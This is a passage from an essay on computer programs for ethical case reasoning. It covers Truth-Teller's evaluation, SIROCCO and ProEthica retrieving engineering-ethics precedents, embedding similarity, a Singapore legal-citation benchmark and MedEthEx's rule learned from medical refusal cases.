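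The marks also came from a small group that was not wholly independent. The acknowledgements list five people who took part in the evaluation, including Carson Strong, whose account of casuistry had helped to inspire the program. Another was Matt Keefer, apparently the Pittsburgh researcher who co-wrote *Ethical Reasoning Strategies and Their Relation to Case-Based Instruction* with Ashley a year later (Ashley and Keefer, 1996). Hiding the origin of the texts should have limited any favouritism, but a careful marker could have guessed which ones the program had written because it repeats stiff phrases such as "share the general reason to produce benefit".

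In the second experiment, context sensitivity went from the lowest of the program's three averages to the highest. McLaren and Ashley attribute the higher marks at least partly to the design, because readers can more easily notice that a program responds to context after seeing it treat the same case in five ways. This is plausible, since someone who reads only the comparison of Victor and Terry cannot tell whether the program would have written much the same about Victor and Josh. But the rise of 0.9 is weak evidence, because each ethicist gave only one mark per scale for the whole set and no human set was available for comparison.

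### What the ethicists criticized

Several ethicists objected that Truth-Teller did not generate hypothetical questions. It treated the facts as fixed, whereas a person thinking about Victor might ask whether an experienced colleague could supervise him, or whether the client had chosen him because he was cheap. HYPO could already suggest changes of fact that would help one side. McLaren and Ashley considered adding something like HYPO's factors to Truth-Teller, but noted that hypothetical questions would require a more elaborate representation of reasons, actions and people.

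The ethicists also tended to question the abstract matches. One disliked that the program had matched enhancing one's professional status with making money under the heading "producing benefit". McLaren and Ashley wondered whether a narrower heading, such as selfish benefits from a job, would fit better. They also thought people might usually look for exact matches when reflecting on a dilemma, and said they still had to find out when an abstract match was interesting.

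This is Goodman's problem again, because any two reasons match under a sufficiently general heading. The tree has only four headings at the top, so matches at that level are common. Suppose the reasons for telling the truth in each of two cases fall under two of the four headings, chosen at random. Only one of the six possible pairs of headings has nothing in common with any given pair, so the two cases will share at least one heading five times out of six. An abstract match is therefore poor evidence that two dilemmas are alike in a way that matters. Narrower headings would make matches rarer and more informative, but would also miss some good analogies between very different situations.

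### Marks as a measure of moral reasoning

One reason expert ratings suit a program like Truth-Teller is that there is no correct comparison of Victor and Terry to check its text against, but an ethicist can still recognize a foolish one. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar recommend assessing reasonableness for a similar reason. They argue that there is often no single right answer where reasonable people disagree. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models, and found that all but one tested the models' verdicts and only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable. McLaren and Ashley had examined the quality of Truth-Teller's reasoning three decades earlier, in a small evaluation that involved no verdicts.

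The marks are harder to interpret as a measure of how good that reasoning was. A 6.3 would mean little if the same ethicists gave a 5 to a careless but fluent comparison. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, included a check on its own scoring. Experts wrote arguments of deliberately low, medium and high quality about 30 ambiguous cases, to test whether the scoring could tell them apart. A few deliberately bad comparisons among the 22 texts would have provided a similar check on Truth-Teller's marks.

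Completeness is especially hard to score because a moral problem has so many aspects that two good answers may cover different ones. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) shows how much the scoring method can matter. MoReBench had collected expert-written scoring guides for 1,000 cases, and language models did poorly when their free answers were scored against these guides. The 2026 paper instead had the models write guides themselves, as the experts had done. The models' guides came closer to the experts' guides than the free answers had, and the paper argues that many of the remaining differences may reflect only how many considerations most moral problems involve. The five ethicists in 1995 had a general description of each scale but no list of points to look for. They gave the set of texts that included the comparison of Victor and Terry an average of 6.9 for completeness, although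 that comparison left out Sammie's distress and the possible harm to Victor's client.

The ethicists' marks also could not separate the program's contribution from the coder's. If a text impressed an ethicist by mentioning the coach's example to the children, the coder had supplied that reason. Snoswell and colleagues use the term "moral packaging" for scenarios in which someone has already highlighted the morally relevant features. They found that almost all the papers in their survey used such scenarios, and Truth-Teller's cases are an extreme example because they contain almost nothing else. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into five skills: identifying the relevant features, weighting them, assigning moral reasons to them, reaching a coherent judgment and recognizing what information is missing. In Truth-Teller, the coder identified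 the features and supplied the reasons, while the program did some of the weighting and did not attempt the last two skills.

The program also did not select the cases it compared, since McLaren and Ashley chose the pairs at random or picked them for the test. Someone with a new dilemma must first find an old case worth comparing it with, and McLaren made that search the main task of his next program, SIROCCO.

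## SIROCCO: precedent retrieval tested against an ethics board's decisions

For this program McLaren used an existing collection of judged cases, the opinions of the Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). According to NSPE, the society created the board in 1954 to give expert opinions on how its code of ethics applies to specific circumstances. The board has seven members, all licensed engineers appointed by the society's president, and the collection now contains more than 650 opinions. A typical opinion states the facts and an ethical question, discusses the relevant parts of the code and earlier cases, and gives a conclusion.

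Unlike Truth-Teller's dilemmas, the opinions included verdicts and a record of what experts had thought relevant to them. SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes) takes a description of a new problem and returns provisions of the code and past cases that may bear on it, but it does not give a verdict. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (McLaren and Ashley, 1999) presents the system as a way to help engineers and students analyze new cases.

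### Two engineers who kept quiet

The board's Case 90-5, published online as NSPE's *Failure To Report Information Affecting Public Safety*, is a good example of the problems the board handles. Tenants sue the owner of their apartment building to make him repair defects that affect the quality of use. The owner's attorney hires an engineer, "Engineer A", to inspect the building and testify for the owner. Engineer A discovers serious structural defects that the tenants' suit does not mention, and he believes they are an immediate threat to the tenants' safety. He tells the attorney, who replies that he must keep the defects confidential because they are part of a lawsuit. Engineer A complies, and the board concluded that he had acted unethically.

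The board had dealt with a similar problem the year before, in Case 89-7. In NSPE's *Duty To Report Safety Violations* (1989), a client who plans to sell an occupied 60-year-old apartment building hires an engineer to investigate its structure. They agree that the report will remain confidential, and the client makes clear that he will not repair anything before the sale. The engineer learns of deficiencies but does not report them to the authorities. The board also found this silence unethical.

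Anyone judging the second engineer would want to know about the first. But an engineer with a problem of his own would have to search hundreds of opinions for the useful ones, and might not know which words to look for. SIROCCO was an attempt to automate this search.

### Principles defined by their applications

Reading the code cannot always replace searching old cases, because the code's wording often leaves the answer open. Section II.1.c, for instance, requires engineers to keep a client's information confidential unless the law or the code itself authorizes or requires disclosure. In one opinion, NSPE's board remarked that it had interpreted this section in three earlier cases without outlining its scope. It was still unclear which laws, or which other parts of the code, would release an engineer from the duty of confidentiality.

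McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that it is difficult, if not impossible, to define ethical principles intensionally, meaning by conditions from which someone could deduce a verdict. For example, "unmarried man" defines "bachelor" intensionally, while a list of bachelors would define it extensionally. He says that experts "operationalize" principles when they explain their decisions by linking the principles to the specific facts of each case, and that these links amount to extensional definitions of the principles.

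The board's opinions on secrecy contain several kinds of operationalization. The simplest ties a provision to the facts that make it apply. Public safety is a broad term, but Case 90-5 established that the provision applies at least when an engineer knows of dangerous structural defects in a building where people live. The board may also decide which of two provisions prevails on certain facts, as it did when it put the tenants' safety above the attorney's demand for secrecy.

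The board of NSPE also draws on past cases. In one later opinion, it traced how it had used Section II.4 of the code. It had applied the section to employed engineers who learn their employers' secrets, as in a 1961 case, and more recently to engineers in private practice, who have obligations to their clients and to the public. The board then pointed out that the facts before it differed somewhat from those of Case 89-7. Lawyers distinguish precedents in the same way, but the board was doing so to work out what its own code required.

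An extensional definition in logic is a complete list. The prime numbers below 20 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, and anyone with that list can classify every number below 20 without knowing what a prime is. The board's list for "public safety" can never be complete, because new buildings keep developing new defects. To extend the list to a new case, a person or program has to judge whether the case is like those already on it. McLaren's idea therefore leaves the problem of relevant similarity in place, but it gives a program better material, because the links record which facts the experts treated as important.

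### A case as a chronology

SIROCCO could not read the board's prose. People had to transcribe each case into a restricted language, which McLaren and Ashley describe as limited but expressive enough to represent a wide range of ethics cases. The transcription breaks the story into short statements of fact, each with its participants, and puts them in order of time. Case 90-5 might come out like this:

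1. The owner owns the building.
2. The attorney hires Engineer A to inspect it.
3. Engineer A discovers a danger to the tenants.
4. The attorney tells Engineer A to keep the danger secret.
5. Engineer A tells nobody else.

For this case, a list of factors like those used in formal models of precedent might contain only "danger to the public" and "duty of confidentiality". A chronology records who did what to whom, and it leaves some of what matters to be decided later.

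The transcriptions of stored cases also include the board's operationalizations. For example, if the board relied on the duty to protect the public because an engineer knew of a danger and told nobody, the coder links that duty to those two facts. The coder also records which earlier cases the board cited.

### How the program finds a precedent

SIROCCO searches in two stages. The first, which is quick and rough, compares the kinds of fact in the new case with those in every stored case and keeps the cases that overlap most. At this stage, two cases can look alike because both involve hiring, a hazard and a demand for secrecy, even if the client silences the engineer in one and the engineer silences a junior colleague in the other.

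The second stage checks whether the facts fit together in the same way. Like Gentner's structure-mapping, it looks for a consistent pairing, in which each person in one case corresponds to one person in the other. If two cases have ten facts each, the facts can be paired one to one in 3,628,800 ways. Checking every pairing would be slow, so the program needs the rough first stage and a faster method for the second.

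The program uses A* search, a standard AI technique for finding the lowest-penalty route to a goal. It builds a pairing one fact at a time. For each partial pairing, it adds the penalty so far to an optimistic estimate of the penalty for the rest, and it always continues with the partial pairing that has the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete pairing it selects this way is the best available.

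The two secrecy cases show why the program may have to change course. This example uses invented penalties of 0 for an exact match, 1 for a looser match, and 2 for an unmatched fact.

| Fact in Case 90-5 | Closest fact in Case 89-7 | Cost of the match |
|---|---|---|
| The owner owns the building | The client owns the building | 0 |
| The attorney hires Engineer A | The client hires the engineer | 0 |
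| Engineer A discovers a danger | The engineer learns of deficiencies | 0 |
| The attorney tells Engineer A to keep the danger secret | The client and the engineer agree on secrecy | 1 |
| Engineer A tells nobody else | The engineer does not tell the authorities | 0 |

The cases are hard to match because the client in the earlier case does two jobs, which the owner and the attorney share in the later one. Both buildings have an owner, so the search first pairs the owner with the client. This pairing adds no penalty, and the remaining facts must add at least 1, so the estimated total is 1. Leaving the first fact unmatched would give an estimate of 3.

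The initially promising option has already paired the client with the owner, so the attorney's hiring of Engineer A matches nothing, and the estimate rises to 3. The danger matches, but the attorney's demand for secrecy does not, and the estimate rises to 4. The program then returns to the option it had put aside at 3. That option leaves the owner unpaired, so the attorney can be paired with the client. The hiring, the danger, the demand for secrecy and the silence then all match, and the total stays at 3. Every other option would total at least 4, so the search stops.

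This is the right pairing, because Case 89-7 is useful for its example of a client who hired the engineer and also wanted his silence, and it hardly matters who owned the building. But the search found this pairing only because the hiring and the demand for secrecy outnumbered the ownership. If the coder had added several more facts about the owner, such as that he collected the rent and received the tenants' complaints, and the earlier case had contained similar facts, the other pairing could have scored best.

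After matching the facts, SIROCCO can use the operationalization links. In the earlier case, the board tied the duty to protect the public to the engineer's knowledge and his silence, and both facts have matches in the new case. SIROCCO can therefore suggest that provision, along with past cases the board cited for the same facts. The links also help with partial matches. Suppose another engineer has signed a confidentiality agreement about a building in perfect condition. His case resembles Case 89-7 in several ways, but nothing in it corresponds to the danger, so the links support suggesting the provision on confidentiality and leaving out the one on safety.

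### The retrieval experiment

McLaren hypothesized that extensionally defined principles and cited past cases would help predict which principles and cases are relevant to a new problem. He could test this against the board's own opinions by giving the program the facts of a decided case, hiding the rest of the opinion, and comparing the program's suggestions with the provisions and precedents the board had cited.

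Suppose the board cited five items and the program suggests eight, including four of those five. Its recall is 80 per cent, the share of the board's items that it found, and its precision is 50 per cent, the share of its suggestions that were correct. A program could reach perfect recall by suggesting the entire code and every stored case, so a fair score has to depend on both recall and precision.

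McLaren compared SIROCCO with two other programs. One was a version of SIROCCO that did not use the operationalization information, included to show what that information contributed (an ablation experiment). The other was a full-text retrieval program, which searches the words of the documents and also had no access to the experts' links. The complete SIROCCO did better than both.

The ablation is the more informative of the two comparisons. SIROCCO and the full-text program differed in many ways, including their input. SIROCCO worked from careful human transcriptions and the other program from ordinary text, so SIROCCO might have scored higher simply because people had already done much of the work of interpreting the cases. The ablated version was the same system without the links between principles and facts, so its lower score is good evidence that those links help to find relevant material,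 as McLaren had set out to show.

Beating two rivals shows only relative performance, and SIROCCO could still miss many of the precedents that an engineer needs. The test also treated the board's citations as the correct answers, so an apt precedent that the board had overlooked would count as an error. If the board cited a specific rule about reporting hazards and the program suggested the general duty to protect the public, someone would have to decide whether this was a mistake or a near miss. That decision also requires a judgment of relevant similarity, between principles rather than cases.

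Agreement with the board also does not show that the board was right. Its members are experts on the code, but they are seven engineers judging other engineers, and members of the public might see some of the cases differently. NSPE itself warns in its *Board of Ethical Review Cases* that opinions from before 1980 are for historical purposes only and may no longer be valid, because the code, the law and the regulations have changed. In 1978, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that the society's ban on competitive bidding broke antitrust law.

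McLaren and Ashley worked from volumes of opinions covering 1958 to 1996, which fell on both sides of that line. A program that learns from the board's links between principles and facts will learn the outdated links along with the current ones. This fault is manageable in a retrieval program, which can show the date of each case so that the user can look up the current code, but it would be far more serious in a program that turned the precedents into verdicts.

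### A test of chronology that failed

McLaren and Ashley took care to record the order of events, which could reasonably be expected to matter. An engineer who tells a client about a conflict of interest before signing a contract has behaved properly, but one who does so only after signing may have broken the code, even though a list of the facts without their order would be the same for both. McLaren and Ashley (2011) explain in *Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning?* that SIROCCO used the order of events to help determine whether and how someone had violated a norm, and whether two cases were analogous at a deeper level.

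They then tested how much time order helped in retrieving the relevant norms and cases, and the results were negative. To their credit, they published these results. They argued that time order could still be useful for representing legal cases as narratives.

One possible explanation is that the order of events is mostly predictable. Engineers are hired before they inspect, and inspect before they report, so a program given these facts gains little from also being given their order. Another is that order may affect the verdict more than it affects which precedents are relevant. The same opinions on conflicts of interest would be relevant to an engineer who disclosed in time and one who disclosed too late, even though the verdicts would differ. If so, a retrieval test was poorly suited to detecting the benefit, and a program that had to reach verdicts might still need the chronology.

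### Transcription

The program's success depended on the people who turned opinions into chronologies. SIROCCO came with support for non-specialist "case enterers", who translated the written facts into a form the program could process. This made a large case base more practical, but different people might describe similar events in different words. If one recorded that an attorney "instructs" an engineer and another that a client "requests" something, the program might fail to match the two events. McLaren and Ashley therefore built a web tool for entering cases, partly to make the transcriptions more consistent. They also tested how sensitive the first stage of retrieval was to small variations in the description of a case.

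A web form can make every case enterer use the same word for an act, but it can't ensure that the word is fair, which is the harder problem. In its statement of the facts of Case 90-5, NSPE's board wrote that Engineer A complied with the attorney's request. In the question that follows, it asked whether it was ethical for him to "conceal" what he knew. Both words describe the same act, but a case enterer who picks either "comply" or "conceal" takes a side, as with "killed" and "let the patient die".

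The board had also done much of the work of selecting relevant facts before the case enterers began. Its published statements of fact are short and mostly relevant to the outcome, because their writers were explaining a decision. An engineer with a live problem has a messier story and does not yet know which parts of it matter. He might mention that the attorney is an old friend and leave out that the tenants are still in the building. Snoswell and colleagues' complaint about "moral packaging" therefore applies to SIROCCO's test too, although a chronology contains less of it than Truth-Teller's lists of reasons did. The program's performance on an engineer's own account may differ from its performance on the board's.

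### Why SIROCCO stops short of a verdict

SIROCCO leaves its user to decide whether to apply the verdict in Case 89-7 to Case 90-5, though a program that had matched the two cases so closely could easily copy it. In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, McLaren describes several difficulties that are reasons for caution here. People bring very varied premises, beliefs and principles to ethical decisions. Nobody fully understands these, and they are often bound up with religious belief. McLaren asks how anyone could distil such characteristics into a program.

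These difficulties matter less for retrieval than for judgment. Two engineers with different religious beliefs can both use a list of relevant precedents, even if they later disagree about those cases. A wrong suggestion also does less harm, because reading an irrelevant case wastes a few minutes, while following a bad verdict may leave tenants in a dangerous building. The engineer remains responsible for the decision, whatever the program's output.

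The choice of precedents can still influence the decision. Someone who sees only opinions about loyalty to clients may never consider the tenants. Poor recall is probably more dangerous than poor precision in such a program, because users can check the precedents it supplies but can't easily find the ones it misses.

By 2005 McLaren was planning to base an intelligent ethics tutor on one of his two programs. Either is suitable for teaching, since a student learns more from working out whether Case 89-7 governs a problem than from being told that it does. Even an imperfect match can be useful in a tutor, because explaining how a similar-looking case differs in some important way is a good exercise.

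### Whether SIROCCO reasons without principles

SIROCCO belongs to the casuist tradition because it works from decided cases, but it offers little support for strict particularism, because its inputs and outputs both include provisions of a code. The ablation experiment suggests that it does worse without the connections between principles and facts. This looks like evidence for Strong's view that people who reason from cases rely partly on principles, and against the idea that they can simply compare the facts.

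The program, however, uses a principle as a label for a group of past cases, whereas a traditional generalist would deduce verdicts from it. It never deduces from "protect the public" that Engineer A must speak. It doesn't need to understand the provision, which could be called "Rule 17" as long as its links to past facts stayed in place. Cases that share a label may look quite different. A collapsing balcony and a contaminated well have few facts in common, but the label marks them as cases that experts once treated alike. Particularists can accept principles of this sort, since a label that summarizes past verdicts does not determine the next verdict.

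The generalist can fairly reply that the board's members did understand the principle. They read the code, decided what it required in each case, and recorded the results. SIROCCO can do without the principle's meaning only because the people who made the links understood it. On this view, the program shows how far one can get with the products of principled reasoning, but shows little about whether the board could have reasoned without principles.

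The experiment could not settle the dispute between particularists and generalists, because an operationalization both names a principle and selects the facts that the board thought important, and either could have improved the retrieval. A particularist would expect most of the benefit to come from the selection of facts, which records what a trained judge noticed, while a generalist would expect the principle to matter as well. A researcher could separate the two effects by building a version of SIROCCO that is given the facts the board stressed in each case but not the provisions the board linked them to. If that version did as well as the complete program, the principles would have served only as labels for what the experts considered relevant.

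## Precedent retrieval with language models

SIROCCO needed people to turn each of the board's opinions into a chronology that the program could compare. A large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text to predict words, can read the opinions directly. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) describes a successor to SIROCCO that uses a language model in this way. The system uses the same collection of engineering opinions and builds on McLaren's idea that decided cases define a principle. Rauch (2025) said in an earlier paper, *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, that the system should help professionals decide and not replace their judgment.

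### Nine kinds of component

ProEthica breaks a case into nine kinds of component. A role, such as engineer, carries general principles, which lead to specific obligations. States describe the situation, and resources describe the knowledge available in it. Events prompt people to act, while capabilities and constraints limit what they can or may do.

The language model extracts these components in three passes, each using the results of the one before. Each item it records should fit a definition in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of defined concepts, and a person has to approve any additions to the ontology. This helps with a difficulty SIROCCO's case enterers had, because "instructs" and "requests" can both go under one defined concept.

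Rauch and Weber demonstrate the process on Case 24-2, which NSPE (2025) announced along with four other new cases. It concerns an engineer who used AI in his work, including AI-assisted drafting tools for design documents. The extraction produced 133 items:

| Pass | Component | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Roles | 4 | Engineer |
| Context | States | 16 | Engineer lacks AI competence |
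| Context | Resources | 29 | Section II.1.a of the code |
| Norms | Principles | 18 | Hold paramount public safety |
| Norms | Obligations | 18 | Verify AI-generated designs |
| Norms | Constraints | 18 | Cannot certify beyond competence |
| Norms | Capabilities | 20 | Can hire specialists |
| Time | Events | 3 | Client requests AI design |
| Time | Actions | 7 | Uses AI without verification |

The last pass also recorded 12 temporal relations and six causal chains. The user then edited five definitions, approved three new concepts and adjusted one of the chains.

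In the next phase, ProEthica looks for conflicts among these items. It found, for example, that the duty to deliver on time conflicted with the duty to validate the design. It also listed five things the engineer could have done instead, such as hiring a specialist or declining the project. Listing the options is the second of Strong's five steps, and SIROCCO did not include it. Finally, the program compared the case with 23 similar precedents.

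Two of the examples in the table are hard to reconcile with the questions NSPE's board considered. The board asked whether using the drafting tools was ethical given that the engineer had "reviewed the design at a high level". That review may well have been inadequate, but "uses AI without verification" goes further and decides the question against him. The other example says the client requested an AI design, which would make it odd for the board to ask whether the engineer should have told the client about the AI. These entries may just be clumsy abbreviations, but a program that searches with them will look for clients who asked for AI instead of clients who did not know about it. A human reviewer checked the items, but could easily have missed a plausible mistake among 133 of them.

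### Nearness in an embedding

To find precedents, ProEthica uses text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a passage, and training gives similar lists to passages that have similar meanings or occur in similar contexts. Programs usually compare two lists *a* and *b* by cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

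Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, for how much a passage concerns buildings, water and concealment. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and usually none of them has such a clear meaning.)

| Passage | Buildings | Water | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer hides the danger of a balcony | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| An engineer reports the danger of a balcony | 3 | 0 | 0 |
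| A chemist hides the contamination of a well | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The first passage has a similarity of 0.95 with the second and 0.10 with the third. Someone judging the first engineer would learn more from the chemist, who also kept quiet about a danger, but the program would rank the chemist's case last. If we multiply the concealment column by nine, the similarities become 0.32 and 0.90, and the order reverses. The choice of weights in Tversky's formula had the same effect. In an embedding, training sets the weights, and nobody can look up how much concealment counts.

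Ordinary text embeddings are trained without moral verdicts, unlike the similarity space of a network trained on judged cases, so there is little reason to expect the distance between two cases' embeddings to reflect how morally relevant one case is to the other.

*Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) explains how ProEthica reduces this problem by embedding each item separately. The engineer's silence can then match the chemist's, even though one case involves balconies and the other wells. A user can trace a similarity score to the items that produced it, and may see that two cases share a principle while the people in them acted differently. But the program must still combine the scores to rank whole cases, so someone has to decide how much weight to give a shared role relative to a shared action.

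### High scores for near-copies

*What the Scores Miss* (2026) describes a drafting tool for UK judges that shows how much similarity and analogy can differ. The tool searches about 4,000 judgments from the Supreme Court and the Upper Tribunal. When a judge presses the tab key, it finds the sentences whose embeddings are most similar to that of the draft's last 100 characters. It never writes new text, so it cannot invent a precedent.

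The developers compared four versions, which differed in the background information they attached to each sentence before embedding it. They collected ten suggestions from each version for each of eight test texts and graded all 320 on whether they offered a legal analogy. An expert in Irish and UK common law then corrected the grades. Suggestions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 often repeated the input almost word for word, and the most similar suggestions were often among the worst analogies.

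Judges often quote the same passage from a landmark decision, so a search can return many copies of it. These copies match the original as closely as possible, but they add no second case to compare. They may also mislead, because many courts can seem to have reached the same view independently when all of them are repeating a single source.

The expert ranked the four versions in the same order as their average similarity scores, except that the top two were swapped. Average similarity therefore seems to have been a fair guide to which version was better, though individual scores were a poor guide to which suggestion to read. The evaluation was small, and its one expert corrected grades that the developers had already given. Still, the embedding model they used had come first in a benchmark for retrieving UK law, so a weak model is unlikely to explain the copies.

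### How many of the board's precedents ProEthica found

Rauch and Weber tested ProEthica much as McLaren had tested SIROCCO, by checking whether it could find the precedents the board had cited. Across 119 cases, the methods that used components recovered cited precedents at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection. They also did better than a baseline that embedded the text of the opinions section by section. Rauch's doctoral dissertation, *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (2026), also reports higher recovery rates than this baseline. The comparison with the baseline is more useful than the one with random selection, because it suggests that breaking cases into components improves retrieval over ordinary text similarity.

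The comparison with chance is harder to interpret because it depends on how many cases the program returns. If a program picked ten of the other 118 cases at random, it would find 8.5 per cent of the cited precedents on average, so 3 to 8 times that rate would be 25 to 68 per cent. With five results, the same multiples would mean only 13 to 34 per cent. With twenty, even a perfect program could not do better than 5.9 times chance.

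### Adding a principle to the query

SIROCCO did better with the links between principles and facts than without them. A much larger study of legal citations offers evidence on whether principles also help language models. For *SG-LegalCite*, Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 8,523 judgments of the Singapore Supreme Court. They used a language model to summarize each judgment's facts in two or three sentences and to extract the legal principle for which the court had cited each earlier case. This produced 100,890 pairs of cited cases and principles.

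They then trained 11 retrieval systems to rank the cited case above others. In each test, a system had to find one cited case among 999 that the researchers had picked at random. Nearly every system did better when the query contained the principle as well as the facts. For two of the systems, the general-purpose SBERT and the legal language model SaulLM-7B, Lee and colleagues also tried adding other information. The table gives the percentage of searches that put the cited case in the top twenty:

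| Added to the facts | SBERT | SaulLM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.2 | 37.5 |
| Text surrounding the citation | 46.7 | 49.9 |
| Area of law | 49.0 | 47.1 |
| Legal question | 50.2 | 77.1 |
| Legal principle | 45.8 | 77.2 |

Random selection would find the cited case 2 per cent of the time. Given only the facts, SaulLM-7B did almost 19 times better than chance, but it still missed the cited case in five searches out of eight. Although this multiple is higher than ProEthica's, multiples of chance depend too much on the number of candidates to show which system is better.

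Lee and colleagues conclude that explicit principles are a strong signal for retrieval. The table supports this, but the legal question did as well as the principle for SaulLM-7B and slightly better for SBERT, even though a question such as "whether the duty of care was breached" does not state what the law requires. Much of the benefit may come from directing the search to the right part of the dispute, which either the question or the principle would do. Each judgment contributed about twelve citations on average, all of which shared one short summary of the facts, and a citation about damages might have little to do with most of that summary.

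The SIROCCO experiment left open whether the principles themselves had helped or only the experts' selection of important facts. The result for legal questions favours the second explanation, though not decisively, because "duty of care" is already a legal concept and someone has to understand the law to ask about it.

The two experiments also differed in where the principles appeared. For SIROCCO, coders had attached them to the stored cases. In the Singapore benchmark, the principle was in the query and came from the judgment that cited the precedent. A lawyer starting on a new dispute would not have that statement of principle, because the court wrote it after working out why the precedent mattered. The court may also have echoed the precedent's wording.

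Lee and colleagues tested this more realistic situation on 50 cases by asking a language model to predict the principle from the facts. SaulLM-7B found the cited case in its top twenty 19 times with the facts alone, 22 times with the predicted principle and 39 times with the court's own principle. Three more successes in 50 searches could easily be luck, though Lee and colleagues call the benefit of the predicted principle substantial. Most of the gain required knowing the court's principle beforehand, and identifying that principle is a large part of the legal work.

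The same caution applies to ProEthica. Its analysis of Case 24-2 began with an opinion that contained the board's discussion and conclusions as well as the facts. This is sensible for building a store of precedents, but in a retrieval test, components taken from the discussion would include what the board thought mattered. An engineer with a new problem can supply only facts. McLaren's experiment avoided this problem by giving SIROCCO only the facts.

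### Relevant precedents that the board did not cite

All these retrieval scores except those for the judges' tool treat citations as the correct answers, as SIROCCO's test did. A board may cite two of five relevant precedents because two are enough to support its conclusion, or because nobody remembered the others. Finding precedents in the engineering collection is still mostly manual work. NSPE's database lets users search by subject, keyword, year and section of the code. If board members search by section, they will tend to cite cases that involve the same section, and a program that compares code provisions will recover those citations easily. The program would then reproduce a search habit, and might still miss a case like the chemist's that falls under another heading.

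An opinion from 1990 cannot cite one from 2020, even if the later case is the closest analogy in the collection. A fair test therefore has to leave out later opinions, or it will count some of the program's best suggestions as mistakes.

Recovering a citation also does not show that the program found the case for the right reason. A board may cite a precedent to follow it or to explain why it does not apply, and a retrieval score counts both as successes. The Singapore benchmark at least records the principle behind each citation. To deal with the uncited cases, researchers could mix the program's suggestions with the board's citations and ask experts to judge the relevance of each case without knowing its source.

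Rauch's dissertation does include a study with people, but it tested a different part of the system. Evaluators with engineering training looked at the five views in which ProEthica presents its analysis of a case and judged each one helpful. Engineers are suitable judges of helpfulness, since they are among the people who would use the program. Their approval is weaker evidence that the analysis is correct, because a clear layout can make a mistaken analysis seem helpful too. They were also unlikely to notice that the program had failed to retrieve a relevant opinion, unless they already knew the board's collection well.

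## Programs that induced a rule or a general pattern from judged cases

SIROCCO and ProEthica find old cases and leave the verdict to the user. Other researchers wanted to use old verdicts to settle new cases, and most of them first tried to extract a rule or general pattern from the examples. A generalist would use cases in the same way, to reach a principle that can then decide new cases without reference to the old ones.

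The MedEthEx team, a philosopher and two computer scientists, wanted to learn a decision procedure from cases on which ethicists already agreed. They accepted W. D. Ross's theory of competing duties, but Ross left people to resolve conflicts between duties by intuition. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) object that this lets people rationalize whatever they feel like doing.

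### One dilemma about refusing treatment

MedEthEx deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended. The health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

Each option receives a score for each of three duties. For avoiding harm, −2 means the option will probably lead to severe, preventable harm, and +2 means it will probably prevent such harm. The scores for beneficence work the same way, but concern improvements in the patient's quality of life. For respect for autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the health worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free enough from outside pressure and from inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

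In the first training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The antibiotic would almost certainly cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him.

| Option | Avoiding harm | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Difference | −4 | −4 | +3 |

According to Anderson and colleagues, the correct verdict is to accept. They took their verdicts from the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from their project's ethicist.

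In the other three training cases, the refusal is less than fully autonomous. One patient refuses a medicine that would only ease some symptoms of a virus, because he has heard false rumours about it, and the doctor should accept his refusal. The doctor should try again with the other two patients. One has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. The other refuses safe surgery for a large growth on his face, apparently because he is depressed.

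The program learned from these four cases that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm to any degree or severely violate the duty of beneficence. Anderson and Anderson (2009), in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, believe that nobody had stated this principle before, although it was implicit in the ethicists' verdicts. They also used it in EthEl, a program that reminds patients to take medicine and decides whether a refusal is serious enough to report to a supervisor.

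The domain is tiny. There are three levels of preventable harm, three levels of lost benefit and two kinds of refusal, which makes 18 distinct cases. The rule accepts the refusal in all nine cases where it is fully autonomous. It divides the other nine as follows, with the three training cases in brackets:

| Preventable harm | No lost benefit | Some lost benefit | Large lost benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
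| None | accept | accept (rumours) | try again (growth) |
| Some | try again | try again (cancer) | try again |
| Severe | try again | try again | try again |

### What the program added to the examples

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. A positive example is a pair of options with the better one first, and swapping the options gives a negative example. The learned rule is a list of clauses, and the first option is preferable to the second if the pair satisfies any clause. Each clause sets a minimum for the difference between the options on each duty. The program searches for clauses that constrain as few duties as possible while excluding every negative example. For instance, the clause it learned from the religious patient's case requires only a difference of at least 3 in autonomy.

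The program's generalization to 12 of the other 14 cases follows from the four examples, provided that more harm or more lost benefit never weakens the case for trying again. The remaining two cases involve preventable harm and no lost benefit. No training case was like them, and the program extended the verdict from the cancer case to them because nothing in its examples ruled this out.

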